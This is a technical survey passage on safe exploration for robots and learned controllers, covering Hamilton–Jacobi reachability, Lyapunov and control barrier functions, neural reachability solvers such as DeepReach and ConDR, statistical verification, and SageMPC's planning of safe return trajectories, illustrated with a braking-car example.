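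Changing the coordinates can reduce the computation even more. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles the origin and must not hit a round obstacle in the centre. Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 0.5 and the grid has square cells with sides of 1. The four cells around the origin overlap the obstacle, so they count as unsafe. A cell to their right contains the point (1, 0). After one time step of 1.2 seconds, that point has moved to about (0.36, −0.93), which is in one of the unsafe cells. The program therefore removes the cell it started in too, although the point always stays at distance 1 from the origin and never hits the obstacle. The program removes the other cells in the same way until none are left.

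In polar coordinates, each cell covers a range of angles and a range of distances from the origin. As the point moves, its angle changes but its distance does not, so a cell outside the obstacle never leads to one that overlaps the obstacle. A coarse grid is therefore enough. To find where a cell leads, the program converts it back to the original coordinates, applies the motion, and converts the result to polar coordinates. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed this way is also safe in the original coordinates.

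They report that suitable transformations improved on a standard grid by several orders of magnitude in three case studies. In two of them they chose the transformation using knowledge of the system, and in the third they found one with a heuristic. The safe area was known in advance in all three. Choosing a transformation would be harder for a rover exploring unmapped ground, because the shape of the hazards isn't yet known.

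### Which savings survive another state variable

CoLSAFE-MDP's update hardly slows down when the system has another variable, because it changes only the cells near the measurement. With a bandwidth of two grid steps, the numbers are:

| System | States | Cells updated per measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Rover, 2 variables | 10⁴ | 13 |
| Car, 4 variables | 10⁸ | 89 |
| Unicycle, 5 variables | 10¹⁰ | 221 |

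But each measurement then covers a much smaller share of the space. If the hazard depends on all the variables, having a measurement near every state takes at least 770 measurements for the rover and at least 45 million for the unicycle. This problem does not arise if the hazard depends only on position.

GoOSE could save more measurements as the number of variables grows. On a grid with 100 points per axis, a route between opposite corners takes 198 single-axis steps in two dimensions and 495 in five, while the number of states rises from 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. A method that certifies only the states around a route can therefore ignore a larger share of the space. Turchetta and colleagues tested path-finding only in two dimensions, so this remains a prediction. Early stopping might also save more measurements with more variables, but its planning problem takes longer to solve as the optimistic set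 grows.

Coarser cells shrink the grid by a larger factor in higher dimensions, but each new variable still multiplies the grid's size by the number of points on its axis, unless a transformation makes the variable unnecessary. In the circling example, the program could drop the angle because distance from the origin alone determines whether the point will hit the obstacle, but few systems are likely to be that simple.

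After each target measurement, GoOSE, SNO-MDP and CoLSAFE-MDP still have to search the grid for return paths at least once for the pessimistic set and once for the optimistic set. At 40 seconds per search for the unicycle, two searches after each of 525 measurements would alone take almost 12 hours.

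## Representing a continuous safe set by a function

A safe set in a continuous state space contains infinitely many states, so a program cannot list them. It can instead store a function that is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and evaluate it at the system's current state. The boundary of the set is where the function equals zero, or another level the designer has chosen.

The function is hard to find. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the function that marks the largest possible safe set, but its standard solvers again need a grid over the state space. Lyapunov functions and control barrier functions usually mark a smaller set, and someone has to propose a candidate function first.

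### The worst moment on the best trajectory

With a threshold of h = 0, the safety value q(x) is the margin by which state x satisfies the constraint. Each way of controlling the system from x produces a trajectory, and somewhere along it the margin is at its smallest. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives x the best smallest margin that any control can achieve:

W(x) = max over controls of (min over times t of q(x(t)))

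If W(x) is positive, some control keeps the system safe. If it is negative, the system will violate the constraint whatever it does.

Consider again the car whose brakes need 25 metres to stop it from 20 metres per second, which means a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. Its state consists of its distance p from the wall and its speed v towards the wall, and its margin q is simply p. Under full braking it stops after v/8 seconds and v²/16 metres. Gentler braking would take it closer to the wall, so

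W(p, v) = p − v²/16

If the car is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, W is 10 − 25 = −15, and the car will crash. The boundary W = 0 is a curve that gives the distance at which the car has to start braking, which is 1 metre at 4 metres per second, 6.25 metres at 10 and 25 metres at 20. A grid with 100 points per axis would need 10,000 entries to approximate this curve, while the formula needs only the maximum deceleration.

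The method can also allow for a disturbance, such as wind or a slippery road. W is then computed for the best control against the worst disturbance. If a wet road could reduce the car's braking by up to 3 metres per second squared, leaving as little as 5, the car may need 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

Most calculations cover only a fixed period, so they can classify a state as safe even when a later crash is unavoidable. Suppose the car is 17 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the calculation covers one second. Under full braking the car travels 16 metres in that second, so its smallest margin is 1 metre and W is positive. But the car is still moving at 12 metres per second and will hit the wall. The calculation has to cover at least the 2.5 seconds that the car needs to stop.

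### The equation that a solver uses

Few systems have a formula as simple as the car's. Solvers therefore work from an equation that W must satisfy everywhere, which Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, write in this form:

min{ ∂W/∂t + max_u min_d ∇W · f(x, u, d), q(x) − W } = 0

Here f(x, u, d) is the rate at which the state changes under action u and disturbance d, and ∇W is the gradient of W with respect to the state. At the end of the period covered, W equals the current margin q. Before then, W equals q if the worst moment is now, and stays constant along the best trajectory if the worst moment is still ahead.

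The car's formula passes this test. W rises by 1 for each metre of distance and falls by v/8 for each metre per second of speed. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so W changes at the rate −v − (v/8)u. Full braking (u = −8) makes this rate zero, and anything gentler makes it negative.

The slopes of W therefore also identify the safest action. A learning algorithm can choose any action while W is positive, as long as the system switches to the safest action at the boundary.

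### Requiring return to a target

A positive W means the system can stay safe, but it may be unable to get back. Suppose the car has no reverse gear, and home means standing still within one metre of a marker 30 metres from the wall. A car parked 5 metres from the wall is safe forever but can never get home.

The reach-avoid version of the method adds this requirement. It uses a second function r(x), which is positive inside the target:

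R(x) = max over controls and arrival times t of min{ r(x(t)), smallest q up to t }

R(x) is positive only if some trajectory reaches the target without violating the constraint on the way. If the car starts 40 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, it can stop 33.75 metres from the wall and then roll forward to the marker. If it starts 32 metres away at the same speed, it cannot stop until it is 25.75 metres from the wall, which is past the marker. R is therefore negative at that starting state, even though W is 25.75, well above zero.

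A grid solver works backwards in time from the target. After each time step it corrects the value at every grid point, using a rule that Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, include in their solver. With the signs used here, the rule is

R ← max{ r, min{R, q} }

This serves the same purpose as SafeMDP's return operator. To use the rule for exploration, one would set q to the GP's lower confidence bound and the target to a set already known to be safe. The states with positive R would then be the continuous counterpart of the returnable set.

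### Why the grid comes back

A general-purpose solver has no formula for W, so it stores a value at each grid point and estimates the slopes from neighbouring points. In 2020, Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at five state variables. Others had tried seven with a very coarse grid, but numerical errors built up quickly. The limit has changed little since then, with the more recent estimate at five or six variables.

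The speed has changed a great deal. Weekly and Bayen's solver runs on a single workstation graphics card and recomputes the unsafe set for one vehicle pursuing another:

| State variables | Points per axis | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 133,000 | 8.9 ms |
| 3 | 101 | 1.03 million | 102 ms |
| 4 | 31 | 924,000 | 16 ms |
| 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 ms |

If the time grows with the number of grid points and time steps, four variables with 100 points each would take six or seven seconds, compared with 12.7 hours for the 2016 computation, which solved a different problem. Repeating the four-variable computation after each of 525 measurements would take about an hour. But with a fifth variable, a single copy of the values would fill 40 gigabytes, twice the card's memory. Weekly and Bayen say that they "only move the constants" and treat four variables as the limit for real-time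 use.

Grid solutions also contain errors. In the four-variable problem, the new solver's unsafe set was 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller than an established solver's, so it counted more states as safe. The difference came mainly from how each program smoothed the values and handled the edge of the grid. When Weekly and Bayen aligned these settings, the two sets agreed to within 0.6 per cent. On coarse grids, such numerical choices can therefore move the safe boundary noticeably.

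For systems that can be split into parts, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe a method that solves each part on its own small grid and combines the results. This made a ten-variable quadrotor model tractable, but splitting a system does not always preserve safety. Bansal and Tomlin show that, with one pursuer and two evaders, combining the unsafe sets computed for each pair of vehicles misses states from which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other.

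### Learning the dynamics inside a computed safe set

*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu et al., 2014) and *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac et al., 2018) use reachability to protect a system while it learns how it moves. Both start from an approximate model, treat its errors as a disturbance of limited size, and compute the safe set for the worst disturbance within those limits. Any learning algorithm may control the system inside the set, and the system switches to the safest action at the boundary.

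As data come in, a GP estimates the model's errors, and the new limits on those errors give a new safe set. For example, the initial limits might cautiously put the car's braking at only 5 metres per second squared, so that it must stay 40 metres from the wall when travelling at 20 metres per second. If tests then showed that its braking never fell below 7, it could approach to just under 29 metres at the same speed. If the data contradict the limits, the system treats the computed set as less reliable and intervenes earlier.

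Bansal and colleagues report that a quadrotor using this framework learned by trial and error without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. When they introduced a strong external disturbance, the quadrotor retreated safely. This is encouraging for low-dimensional models of complicated vehicles, but a demonstration on one vehicle is little evidence of how often the method would fail.

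Unlike SafeMDP, the framework takes the constraint as given and learns the dynamics. It also limits where the learner may go but does not direct it to informative states, so it does not guarantee that the learner will explore everything it safely could.

### Level sets of a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function E(x) behaves like the energy of a system with friction. It is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step under a given controller. The states with E(x) ≤ c form a level set. If E falls from every state in this set, the system cannot leave it, because leaving would require E to rise above c. The system also keeps moving towards the resting point.

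Such a level set lies in the resting point's region of attraction, which contains all the states from which the controller brings the system to rest there. The level set is also invariant, so if all its states satisfy the safety constraint, the system can return safely to the resting point from any of them.

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use this idea to explore with partly unknown dynamics. If π(x) is the controller's action and f(x, π(x)) is the next state, the basic condition is

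E(f(x, π(x))) < E(x)

for every state in the level set except the resting point. A program checks this on a grid and adds a Lipschitz margin to cover the states in between. Suppose every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. The condition at each grid point becomes

upper bound on E(f(x, π(x))) < E(x) − L_Δ τ

The upper bound comes from a GP model of the dynamics. L_Δ limits how fast the change in E can vary between grid points. It combines the Lipschitz constants of E, the dynamics and the controller:

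L_Δ = L_E L_f (1 + L_π) + L_E

The first term covers the next state, which depends on x both directly and through the action. The second covers the current value E(x).

For example, suppose a controller multiplies the distance x from the resting point by 0.8 at each step, and E(x) = |x|. E then falls by 0.2|x|, and L_Δ is at most 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. On a grid with τ = 0.01, the fall has to exceed 0.018, so the check succeeds only where |x| is greater than 0.09. If the GP's prediction of the next state is also uncertain by 0.05, the fall has to exceed 0.068, and the check succeeds only where |x| is greater than 0.34. Measurements can lower this limit from 0.34 to 0.09, and a finer grid can lower it further. But E does not fall at the resting point, so no grid can certify the states right next to it. The safe seed therefore has to include a small region around the resting point that is guaranteed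 in advance.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. The motor was too weak to recover the rod once it tilted too far, and the initial model had the wrong mass and left out friction. The algorithm took measurements inside the certified level set, trained a neural-network controller and enlarged the set. The pendulum never fell. Krasowski and colleagues place this work in the same group as SafeMDP.

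The pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and its angular speed. Each further variable multiplies the number of grid points to check, so storing the safe set as a function does not remove the computation needed to certify it. If the level sets of E fit the true region of attraction badly, the largest valid one may leave out much of the safe area.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function b(x) is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. It limits how fast the system may approach that boundary. The system may take only actions u that satisfy

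∇b(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α b(x)

The left side is the rate at which b changes, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. b may fall quickly deep inside the set but only slowly near the boundary, and it may not fall at all on the boundary. A system that starts with b = b₀ and always satisfies the inequality keeps b at or above b₀e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

A filter can enforce this at each time step. It leaves the learner's proposed action unchanged if that action satisfies the inequality, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. The filter needs no grid because it evaluates b and its slopes only at the current state. In most mechanical systems the action enters f linearly, so finding the nearest permitted action is a small optimisation problem.

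For the car, W can serve as the barrier function. With b = p − v²/16, the inequality becomes

u ≤ −8 + 8αb/v

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, this gives:

| Distance from the wall | b | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 | +6 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 | 0 |
| 40 m | 15 | −2 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5 | −6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² |

A learner that tries to accelerate when it is 40 metres from the wall has to brake gently instead. A filter that only switches at the boundary would let it accelerate a little longer and then brake as hard as possible. The gentler filter does not necessarily help learning. Krasowski and colleagues tested replacing an unsafe action outright and moving it to the nearest safe one, using a pendulum and a quadrotor. Both methods kept the system safe, but replacement gave the best performance on average across five learning algorithms.

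Finding a valid b is the hard part. At every state in the set, at least one action that the system can actually take has to satisfy the inequality. Three simple attempts for the car show what can go wrong:

- With b = p, the rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the action. Ten metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, the car breaks the inequality with α = 1, and no action can fix it.
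- With b = p − v²/20, the car would need to brake at 10 metres per second squared on the boundary, but its brakes provide only 8.
- With b = p − v²/8, the car always has a suitable action, but it has to stay 50 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, twice as far as necessary.

The best function for the car came from solving the reachability problem first, but that solution is not available for most systems. Bansal and Tomlin note that feasible Lyapunov functions can be difficult to find, especially when the control or disturbance has limits. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *ConDR* about barrier functions, which someone must supply or learn beforehand. A barrier function therefore makes the check at each time step fast, but does not solve the problem of computing a safe set. Like W, it guarantees only that the system can stay safe, not that it can return.

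### Replacing the grid with a neural network

A neural network can store W without a grid. In DeepReach, the network takes a state and a time as input and outputs W. Training doesn't require precomputed values of W. The training program picks random states and times, measures how much the network's output violates the equation for W, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. It starts at the end of the period, where W = q, and gradually works backwards in time.

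The equation contains the slopes of W, so the network has to approximate those accurately as well. Bansal and Tomlin therefore used sine functions inside the network. Networks with more common functions had errors about ten times as large.

On a pursuit problem with three state variables and a known answer, DeepReach misclassified 0.43 per cent of the volume after 16 hours of training. When the same two vehicles were described with six variables, training took 17 hours and the accuracy was almost the same. Training took 20 hours for a three-vehicle problem with nine variables, and 25 hours for a ten-variable reach-avoid problem in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle. On a grid with 100 points per axis, going from three variables to ten would multiply the number of points by 10¹⁴. Bansal and Tomlin suggest that W has a simpler structure than its number of variables implies, at least for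 many common robots. They do not expect the method to overcome the growth in computation with dimension in general. The method also does not guarantee safety, because the network's output contains errors.

Returning to a target is harder to learn than safety alone. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) reports that standard DeepReach training fails on spacecraft docking. The nested minimum and maximum in the reach-avoid equation leave almost no training signal in regions far from the relevant boundary. The paper proposes guiding the network with example trajectories from model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly replans over a short horizon. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) lists other kinds of guidance, including solutions of simpler linear problems. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) points out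 that most of these methods assume a formula for the best action and the worst disturbance.

#### Making the errors fall on the safe side

DeepReach penalises underestimates and overestimates of W equally, but an underestimate only makes the system avoid some safe states, whereas an overestimate may make it crash. For the car, p − v²/8 is a poor approximation of W but a safe one, because it never exceeds the true value.

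Givens and colleagues therefore train their network, ConDR, to stay below the true W. It has the form

W(x, τ) = q(x) − τ × (a positive network output)

where τ is the time remaining, so W can never exceed the current margin. A one-sided penalty pushes the other part of the equation towards the cautious side by a margin ε. A further penalty stops the network from declaring every state unsafe. They prove that the exact solution of this shifted equation lies below the true W by at most ετ. The trained network only approximates that solution, so the proof does not make the network itself safe.

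On the two-aircraft problem with three variables, a newer version of DeepReach misclassified 0.22 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, and ConDR 0.09 per cent. With six variables, the figures were 1.23 and 0.06 per cent. Each network then served as a filter that took control whenever its W was not positive. The first two rows of the table below use starting states known to be safe and a pursuer trained to cause collisions.

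| System | State variables | Collisions, no filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative positions | 3 | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor and obstacle | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

A perfect filter would have prevented every collision in the first two rows. DeepReach's collision rates are much higher than its misclassification rates, probably because its errors lie along the boundary, where the filter has to act. The first two rows describe the same kind of encounter, so ConDR's much higher rate with six variables suggests that the extra variables made W harder to learn near the boundary. In the last two rows, a collision may already have been unavoidable from some starting states, so the lowest achievable rates are unknown.

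The margin ε also protects against some errors in the model. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than in the filter's model. The collision rate stayed about the same until the mismatch reached roughly ε, then increased. With a larger ε, the filter tolerated more mismatch but marked more safe states as unsafe.

#### Systems with up to 80 variables

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, do not use the slopes of W. Their program simulates one step with each control at its highest and lowest setting and compares the values of the resulting states. It also divides the period into short windows and trains a separate network for each, starting with the last window.

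They tested the method on artificial systems with 40 and 80 variables, where it wrongly accepted 2.3 and 2.1 per cent, respectively, of the states that could not reach the target. The correct answer for these systems is known because they split into simple parts, with one variable that nobody controls and many that the controller can set. The tests therefore show that the method can handle many inputs, but a robot with 80 closely connected variables could be much harder.

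### Checking a learned function afterwards

A network with a low average error can still label unsafe states as safe. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) developed a statistical check that later researchers use. The version that Feng and colleagues report looks for a stricter level δ such that the states with W above δ fail at most 1 per cent of the time. The basic procedure is to draw random states from that set, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the failures. If there are too many, δ has to rise, which makes the set smaller.

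The number of simulations needed does not depend on the number of state variables, whereas a grid fine enough to check 13 variables would be impossible to store. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent or more, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs would be at most 0.99ⁿ. For 2,292 runs, this is below one in ten billion, the limit that Feng and colleagues set.

Their quadrotor test shows why the check matters. The quadrotor had to fly through a gate while respecting limits on its speed and rotation:

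| Method | State space claimed safe | State space verified |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReach with MPC examples | 2.1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.7% | 0% |
| Feng and colleagues | 3.7% | 3.65% |

The reinforcement-learning network, trained by simulated trial and error, produced by far the largest predicted safe set, but its controller never succeeded. The verified share for the new method is small partly because gravity makes most random starting states impossible to recover from.

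Givens and colleagues applied a similar check to the equation instead of to simulated flights. They sampled 200,000 states and times and found a limit on the violation of the equation that holds for 99 per cent of the sampled region, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Their proof requires the limit to hold everywhere, so they do not call the result a formal certificate.

Both checks are weaker than the guarantee for SafeMDP, which covers every state at once with high probability. A failure rate of 1 per cent applies to states drawn at random, but an explorer keeps going to the edge of the safe set to learn more. If the bad 1 per cent lies there, the explorer will meet those states much more often than random draws would. The simulations also test only the disturbances included in them.

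During exploration, each measurement can change the certified part of the constraint, and therefore W. Retraining after every measurement would be slow, because training took Feng and colleagues about an hour per problem. In a racing task, they avoided retraining by giving the network an image of the track around the car, so it could work on new tracks. With a network trained on 20 tracks, the car had no collisions in simulated trials on three others, while the unfiltered controller crashed in 48 per cent of trials. A small physical car then completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, at up to 1.5 metres per second.

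The car had a map of the track's edges before the filter was needed, so its constraint was known. An explorer is still learning its map, so it would have to give the network an uncertain map that changes, and a check done on earlier maps might not hold for later ones. Prajapat and colleagues avoid recomputing the whole function by planning one safe return trajectory at a time.

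## Planning a single safe return instead of computing the set

To take one more measurement safely, a robot can plan a single trajectory without computing every state it could return from. The trajectory must pass through an informative state, stay safe throughout, and end in a set already known to be safe. Prajapat and colleagues designed SageMPC, an exploration algorithm for continuous systems, to search for such trajectories one at a time using model predictive control (MPC). The robot's dynamics are known exactly, but the safety constraint q, which has a threshold of zero, is unknown.

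### The states on a safe round trip

The method has an exact definition of the states the robot could visit, even though it never lists them. The reachable returnable set for a time limit T is

R_T(X_s, X_e, S) = {x(t′) : x(0) in X_s, x(T) in X_e, and x(t) in S for all t from 0 to T, for some control signal a and some time t′ ≤ T}

where x(t) follows the dynamics dx/dt = f(x, a). In words, the robot starts in X_s, drives for T seconds without leaving S, and finishes in X_e. Every state it passes through on any such trip belongs to the set. X_s and X_e are usually the same known safe set, written Xₙ, which starts as the safe seed and may grow as measurements come in. S can be the pessimistic set, the optimistic set or the set of states that are really safe, which gives three versions of the definition.

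This definition combines SafeMDP's reach and return operators and adds a time limit. The whole round trip must fit within T, whereas SafeMDP allows a return path of any length. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and has 10 seconds can get at most 5 metres from its base, even if the ground is safe for hundreds of metres. A longer limit enlarges the set but makes each plan harder to compute.

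The simplest version of the algorithm looks for a state in the pessimistic reachable returnable set where the gap between the upper and lower bounds is at least ε. The robot drives there, takes a measurement, drives back to Xₙ and repeats this until no such state remains. It can measure at any such state, rather than only at the widest gap as in SafeMDP, because each such measurement uses up some of the limited information that the robot can gain about q. The planner can therefore choose one that is nearby or in a useful direction.

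### What the solver has to find

To find a trajectory, SageMPC divides it into H steps. The unknowns are the state at each step, the control applied during the step and the step's length Δt. A plan has to meet these conditions:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| x₀ is the robot's current state | The robot can start the plan immediately |
| xₖ₊₁ follows from xₖ and aₖ after time Δtₖ | The robot can physically follow the path |
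| States and controls stay within known limits | The plan respects, for example, the top speed |
| l(xₖ) ≥ 0 at every step before the last | The path stays in the pessimistic safe set |
| u − l ≥ ε at the middle step | The measurement there is informative |
| x_H is in Xₙ | The robot ends where it can stay safe |
| The step lengths add up to at most T | The trip fits into the time limit |

The solver looks for the plan that meets all the conditions and has its measuring point closest to a goal. The measurement always comes at the middle step, but that doesn't have to be halfway through the trip, because the solver also chooses the step lengths.

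Suppose a car stands at the start of a straight track, and the GP has certified the first 12 metres. The car can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared and brake at 8. Any standstill on certified ground belongs to Xₙ. The gap at 10 metres is still wide enough to make a measurement there worthwhile.

If the car accelerates all the way to the measuring point, it arrives at 8.9 metres per second and needs another 5 metres to stop. It would stop 15 metres along the track, on uncertified ground, so the solver must reject the plan even though the measuring point is certified. If the car accelerates for only 8 metres and then brakes, it passes the measuring point at 5.7 metres per second and stops at 12 metres. This plan takes 3 seconds and meets every condition.

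A plan that meets the conditions proves that the robot can return, because the plan includes the return path and the controls for following it. A program can check the proof by simulating the dynamics from the current state and evaluating the lower bound along the path. The check does not depend on how the solver found the plan or whether a better one exists. The program can therefore establish that the measuring point is in the reachable returnable set without examining any state off the path.

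This makes the problem much smaller than computing the set on a grid. In the simulations, the four-variable car had a horizon of 25 steps, which gives about 180 unknowns, compared with 10⁸ states on a grid with 100 points per axis. The five-variable unicycle had 80 steps and about 650 unknowns, compared with 10¹⁰ states. Another state variable would add 26 unknowns to the car's problem but multiply the number of grid states by 100.

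#### What a failed search leaves open

The solver uses sequential quadratic programming. It starts from a guess, replaces the problem with a simpler approximation near that guess, solves the approximation and repeats. It can miss a plan that exists. For example, if the only safe way around an obstacle is on the left, a solver that starts with a guess on the right may keep adjusting that guess without success. SafeMDP's backward search avoids this problem because it finds every certified return path in its graph.

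If the solver fails to find a plan that exists, the robot stays safe because it drives only along plans that meet the conditions. The failure may leave the exploration incomplete, however, because the algorithm treats the absence of a plan as a sign that nothing is left to explore. The proofs rely on each optimisation problem being solved correctly.

#### Safety between the steps

The proofs also require the lower bound to be nonnegative at every moment, but it is checked only at the plan's time steps. With a horizon of 25, 12 steps cover the roughly 2.3 seconds before the measurement in the car's 3-second plan. If these steps were equally long, the car would travel up to about 1.5 metres between checks, so it could cross an uncertified strip narrower than that without any check detecting it.

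SafeMDP has the same problem between grid points, but fixing it along a single path takes much less computation. A program could use more steps or add a Lipschitz margin like the one in Shinde and colleagues' continuous method.

### Replanning without going home

Driving back to Xₙ after every measurement wastes time. SageMPC plans again from wherever the robot took the measurement. A complete round, for a robot trying to reach a destination, goes as follows:

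1. Find the optimistic goal. This is the best place to stand still that the robot might be able to reach and return from, assuming that everything in the optimistic set is safe.
2. Find the pessimistic goal, which is the best such place that the robot can certainly reach and return from, up to the confidence of the bounds. If this goal or the robot's current state is at least as good as the optimistic goal, go there and finish.
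3. Otherwise plan a trip from the current state to an informative point near the optimistic goal and then into Xₙ.
4. Drive to the measuring point, take the measurement and update the GP.
5. Keep the rest of the plan as a stored return, and go back to step 1.

"Best" means the lowest value of a loss function, such as the squared distance to the destination. The optimistic goal need not be safe. If a measurement shows that the robot cannot safely reach and return from it, the goal leaves the optimistic set and the next round selects another. The robot can therefore discover that its destination is unreachable and go to the best reachable place instead, without first exploring everything else. GoOSE chooses its targets on the same principle, but it updates safe sets over a whole grid to do so.

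Steps 1 and 2 are also planning problems. Their definitions again require a round trip, first through the optimistic set and then through the pessimistic one, so the solver can search for a trajectory for each. The user chooses how to measure closeness in step 3. With straight-line distance, if the goal is behind a long wall, the robot first goes to the near side of the wall. It has to take measurements there until the remaining gaps are smaller than ε before it looks further along the wall for a way round. Travel time would be a better measure when the map is good enough to estimate it.

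In the car example, suppose the reading at 10 metres is good and the GP now certifies the ground up to 15 metres. The car is still moving at 5.7 metres per second and braking to stop at 12 metres. It can instead accelerate for 2 metres, brake over the next 3, and stop at 15 metres. If the reading is bad, the car keeps braking and stops at 12 metres as planned.

#### When nothing useful is within reach

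The robot may be unable to find an informative point from its current position. Suppose the robot that moves at 1 metre per second with a limit of 10 seconds has to return to its base each time. It has driven 5 metres east, where it has nothing left to learn, but a point 4 metres west of the base is still uncertain. Driving 9 metres to that point and 4 metres back to the base would take 13 seconds, which is over the limit, whereas a round trip from the base would take 8 seconds.

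If the condition on the gap were strict, the planning problem would have no solution here. SageMPC therefore lets the gap fall short of ε by an amount ν, but penalizes ν heavily. When the solver finds a plan with ν = 0, the robot follows it. When ν is above zero, the robot ignores the new plan's measuring point, follows its stored return to Xₙ and plans again from there with the strict condition. If there is still no informative point, the goals from steps 1 and 2 should already have ended the exploration. Prajapat and colleagues report that the robot rarely had to go back in practice.

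Replanning can also take the robot further than a single round trip, which reaches only 5 metres. After driving 5 metres out, the robot has a new limit of 10 seconds, so it can drive another 2.5 metres and then return over 7.5. The next plan can add another 1.25 metres, and with further replanning the distance from the base can approach 10 metres. The robot still has a certified way home at each stage, but it has less and less time for anything else.

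#### Why a return plan is always available

The planning problem always has a solution as long as the earlier plan remains valid. After the measurement, the robot can follow the rest of that plan into Xₙ, then use the controller that keeps it there until the time limit. This combined trajectory meets every strict condition of the new problem, and a large enough ν covers the gap. The robot may find a better trajectory. It could also fall back on the stored plan if the solver failed to finish in time.

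The argument holds only if the old return path stays certified after the GP changes. The theory ensures this by keeping each state's highest lower bound, but for simplicity the simulations used only the latest bounds. A surprising reading could therefore have lowered the bound below zero along part of that path.

### When stopping counts as returning

The choice of Xₙ determines how much of a trip the robot spends returning. Xₙ can be a single state, such as a standstill at the starting point. In the car simulations, it contained every standstill on certified ground, with a small safety margin. A stationary car can stay stationary indefinitely, so this set is invariant, and it grows whenever the GP certifies more ground. The return part of a plan is then braking to a stop instead of driving back to the start.

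With a limit of 3 seconds, the car on the straight track can drive 12 metres and stop. If it had to be back at the start after 3 seconds, it would have 1.5 seconds in each direction and could get only 3 metres away, assuming it can reverse as quickly as it drives forwards. Driving 12 metres out and back would take 6 seconds. This explains how a horizon of 25 steps could be enough for a car exploring a large area.

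Stopping can replace returning only if the robot can drive on from where it stopped, so Xₙ, like the seed, must allow safe travel between any two of its states. Prajapat and colleagues prove this for the car by dividing the route between two stopping places into a chain of closely spaced stops and moving the car from each to the next. The car may have to edge back and forth, as a driver does when leaving a tight parking space. The proof covers systems that can make small changes of state in any direction, and it requires the stopping places to form one connected area.

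A slope that the rover can only descend violates the first of these conditions. If Xₙ still included every certified standstill, the planner could send the rover to the crater floor and count parking there as a return. On such terrain, Xₙ must exclude stopping places from which the rover cannot drive back, and finding those places is again the returnability problem.

### Measuring near the edge

A robot can map all the safe ground without measuring in the middle of the area it has already certified. If a place might be safe to visit but no certified route leads there, any route to it that might be safe must leave the certified set somewhere. At that crossing point, the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is at least ε, because the optimistic set used for planning contains only states whose upper bound is at least ε. The gap between them is therefore at least ε, so a measurement there is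 informative.

The argument also gives a stopping condition. If every gap along the reachable edge is smaller than ε, no promising route crosses the edge, and the robot has explored everything it can up to this tolerance. The argument assumes the robot can reach the edge and return, which not every system can do.

When the robot also knows a Lipschitz constant L, it can enlarge the certified set with the Lipschitz rule. SageMPC then defines an expander as a state in the enlarged reachable returnable set where the GP's lower bound l(x) ≤ 0. That bound alone certifies such a state with no margin or not at all. Suppose the lower bound along a straight line is 0.4 at 8 metres, reaches zero at 9 metres and is negative beyond that. With L = 0.1 per metre, the state at 8 metres certifies the ground up to 12 metres. The expanders then lie between 9 and 12 metres, provided the robot can get there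 and back, and it can ignore everything closer.

To find expanders, SageMPC needs only the extra condition l(x) ≤ 0 at the measuring point, whereas SafeMDP compares pairs of states. The Lipschitz rule still requires a suitable certified state for each point on the path, but a solver could treat that state as another unknown instead of searching a list for it. If no useful L is available, the set of expanders shrinks to the boundary where l = 0.

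### What the simulations measured

Prajapat and colleagues compared three versions of their algorithm on the simulated five-variable unicycle. SageOC drove back to the safe set after each measurement, SageMPC replanned immediately, and SageMPC-L_q also used the Lipschitz constant and the expanders. All three had a horizon of 80 steps and a time limit of 1 second. The safe set contained a single stationary state, so each plan had to end at the starting position and heading with zero speed.

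The researchers tested the versions on two tasks, exploring as much as possible and reaching a goal. For each task, they generated 10 random environments and ran each version four times in each, for 40 runs per version. No version violated the constraint. In the first task, all of them explored the maximum area, SageMPC finished sooner than SageOC, and SageMPC-L_q was more efficient still. Its expander rule also let it finish early, as soon as the edge held nothing informative.

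In the second task, some goals were unsafe, and the robot had to find the closest place it could safely visit. All versions did so, and they ranked the same in efficiency as in the first task. The expanders made less difference here, because a robot heading for a goal beyond the certified area already takes most of its measurements near the area's edge.

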